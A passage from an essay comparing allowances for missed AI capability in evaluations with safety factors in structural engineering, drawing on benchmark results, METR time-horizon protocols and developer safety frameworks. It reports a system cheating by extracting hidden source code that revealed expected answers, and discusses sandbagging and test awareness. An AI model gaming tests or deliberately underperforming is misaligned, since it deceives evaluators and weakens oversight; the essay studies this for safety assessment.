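| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 | 42 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 | 820 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 | 98 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 | 230 |

At maximum effort, the gap in odds is 42-fold instead of 600-fold, although the score on the better harness is only 1.3 percentage points lower, because small differences in score near 100% produce large differences in odds. The score is based on action efficiency, so its odds can't naturally be read as a chance of success, and they serve here only as a second scale.

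The choice of scale can change which system has the larger gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier system, on the benchmark's public games. The original harness discarded the system's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The ratio of scores is 2.9, larger than Astra's, but the ratio of odds is 4, far smaller than Astra's 42.

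These two results can be used to roughly test a numerical allowance. If an evaluator had adjusted Astra's 62.7% by the gap measured on GPT-5.6 Sol, multiplying the score by 2.9 would have given 181%, which is impossible. Multiplying the odds by 4 would have given 87%, whereas Astra scored 98.6% at the same setting. The adjusted score would have been 13 percentage points short of perfect, nine times the real shortfall. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems played different sets of games, and OpenAI ran the tests on its own system. But it shows that a factor can transfer badly from one system to its successor, even on the same benchmark with similar changes to the harness.

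### A scale without a ceiling at 100%

A multiplying factor works better on a scale of task length. In an example protocol for testing whether systems could do harm on their own, METR (2024) sorted tasks into seven levels by the time they take a person. The lowest level covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each later level covers tasks four times as long. The evaluator adds up the success rates at all levels to get L and converts the total to a horizon in hours:

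H = 4^L / 60

In one of the protocol's examples, a system has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the five easiest levels and zero on the other two, which gives an L of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better tools raised the rate from 0.5 to 0.8 on tasks of 1 to 4 hours and from 0.1 to 0.3 on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, L would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. Raising L by 0.5 doubles the horizon however capable the system was to begin with.

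The tasks still limit how long a horizon the protocol can measure. A system that completed all of them would have a horizon of 273 hours, however capable it really was. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which uses a newer set of tasks and a fitted curve, marks values above 16 hours as unreliable.

### What counts as a success

Like θ, the elicitation ratio depends on the exact definition of the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public system it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the system extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The evaluators calculated its horizon in three ways:

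| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the system, tasks and attempts are the same. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. A ratio between two evaluations means little if one counts cheating as success and the other does not.

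Cheating can also raise a test score above a system's real ability, so that the score is no longer a lower bound. A stolen answer should therefore not count as a success in a test of whether the system can write software, though the theft might reasonably count as evidence that it can break into computers.

### Do developers or evaluators use a number?

OpenAI and Anthropic both recognise the problem, but neither publishes a factor for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing with the best available scaffolds, the most capable settings and a version of the system that rarely refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and writes that it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments, but doesn't explain how. It decides whether a system has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all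 the evidence. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 is an example of this judgement. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical capabilities, the highest level in its framework. Treating a system as possibly over the threshold has the same purpose as a model uncertainty factor, but an outsider cannot work out how large the allowance was.

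The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 sets out capability thresholds and rules for regular risk reports, but it includes no numerical allowance for missed capability. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a system has passed a threshold, and instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety.

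*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside review, scores one developer's framework 75% for showing that its elicitation matches what attackers could manage. The framework tells evaluators to extrapolate from their own resources to those of attackers, but the reviewers wanted to know what resources the developer assumed and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning.

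METR's 2024 protocol provides for an allowance most explicitly. After measuring a system, the evaluator adjusts the score for further elicitation or a larger training run, then compares the result with the thresholds. METR wrote that it had no overall mapping from scores to precautions that it felt able to defend. It offered only one "very conservative" bound, which is that if the measured horizon is below 1 hour, keeping, using or releasing the system, or scaling it up by as much as four times, is unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The bound rests on METR's judgement, and it cannot be turned into a factor because the protocol does not give the horizon at which danger begins.

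The same protocol has a precise rule for random error. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the evaluator repeats the tasks until the interval excludes it, or treats the system as over the threshold. Evaluators can therefore calculate the allowance for random error, but they still set the allowance for missed capability by judgment, much as code committees once chose allowable stresses.

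METR's published horizons include no allowance for capability that its tests do not bring out. Its evaluators use a small set of tasks to choose a scaffold, run the system six times on each task in a larger set, and report the result. That method did not work for GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the system was not far beyond others.

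### Where the comparison with beams fails

No evaluator can observe the full capability of an AI system the way a laboratory can measure a beam's strength by loading it until it breaks. The closest structural case is a shear test in which the beam fails in bending first, so the test gives only a minimum shear strength. Both scores in an elicitation ratio are likewise lower bounds. A ratio close to 1, as in the comparison of scaffolds for Opus 4.5, may mean that both scaffolds bring out nearly all of the system's capability or that both miss the same ability.

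Fine-tuning may still not bring out a system's full capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a system might do better with strategies that no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. It calls how well elicitation works "a messy empirical question". The ratios that evaluators publish may also be unrepresentative, because a tripled score makes a more interesting article than an unchanged one.

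The error also runs mostly in one direction. A strength formula can err either way, but an AI system's real capability is normally at or above its score, unless luck, cheating or answers leaked into its training have inflated the score. If an evaluator keeps the better of two results, the ratio can never fall below 1, and chance alone will push it above 1. Suppose several equally good scaffolds each measure a true success rate of 30% with an independent standard error of 3 percentage points. The better of two results averages 31.7% and the best of four averages 33.1%, which gives ratios of 1.06 and 1.10 with no real gain in capability.

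A third difference is that elicitation methods improve after the test. The ratio for an AI system can keep growing for as long as people use it, whereas a beam does not get stronger when engineers find a better way to load it. Because fine-tuning is cheap, many people can contribute to this growth. How much this matters depends on who has access. A developer that runs a system on its own computers can test it again and restrict it, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen. METR therefore recommends that a decision to publish weights take account of the fine-tuning that others might do.

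Finally, a system may do worse in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it as a research category, which means the company is still working out how to measure it. Its framework calls for elicitation that overcomes sandbagging or for "a conservative upper bound" on what the system would score without it, but gives no method for finding that bound. Anthropic writes that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. METR saw substantial awareness of being tested in GPT-5.6 Sol, although this is not evidence that the system held back.

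A factor based on ordinary elicitation gaps would not cover sandbagging, in which a system deliberately underperforms, because those gaps come from systems that were trying to succeed. Published structural scatter leaves out gross errors in the same way. Sandbagging could also be worst in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a developer most needs an accurate score. Repeating the test would not help, because the system would underperform each time. Evaluators need other evidence, such as records of the system's reasoning or its scores after fine-tuning that rewards full performance.

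### What carries over from structural practice

The available ratios do not support a γ for AI evaluations. There are only a handful, they depend on the scale, and the largest possible value is unknown. Even if the ratios were comparable, the penalty for having few tests would make any factor derived from them very large. Several structural engineering habits are still useful for AI evaluations.

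An evaluator can keep the allowances separate, as the second-generation concrete Eurocode nearly does. Random error, missed capability, future improvements and sandbagging have different causes and need different evidence. If a company states only that it has "incorporated" uncertainty, nobody can update one part of the allowance when better information arrives, which is also the drawback of the concrete factor of 1.5. Separate allowances also make double counting easier to spot. For example, METR's protocol recommends very conservative thresholds because the tests are uncertain, so a large factor on the score might cover the same uncertainty again.

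Validating a simulation on fresh tests also applies to AI evaluation. METR does this when it chooses a scaffold on one set of tasks and measures the time horizon on another, which removes the false gain from picking the best result. METR also suggests that evaluators decide when to stop by asking whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score. Testing with a larger budget or a different scaffold partly answers that question, but agreement between two scaffolds does not prove that no further capability remains.

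A ratio should apply only within its tested range. For an AI system, this means recording the version, tasks, harness, reasoning effort, budget and how cheating was treated. The result should also have an expiry date, since a new scaffold can make it obsolete even if the system has not changed. Engineers reassess bridges when traffic grows, and OpenAI's framework also provides for reassessment as elicitation techniques change.

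An evaluator can also calculate how large the elicitation ratio would have to be to change the decision. If a system has a measured horizon of 1 hour and the threshold is 8 hours, the ratio would have to be 8, and the evaluator can check whether any technique has achieved this on comparable tasks. If the measured horizon is 6 hours, a ratio of 1.33 would be enough, and ordinary differences between scaffolds might produce it. This method needs no agreed factor, but it does need a threshold on the same scale as the score, and it does not protect against sandbagging.
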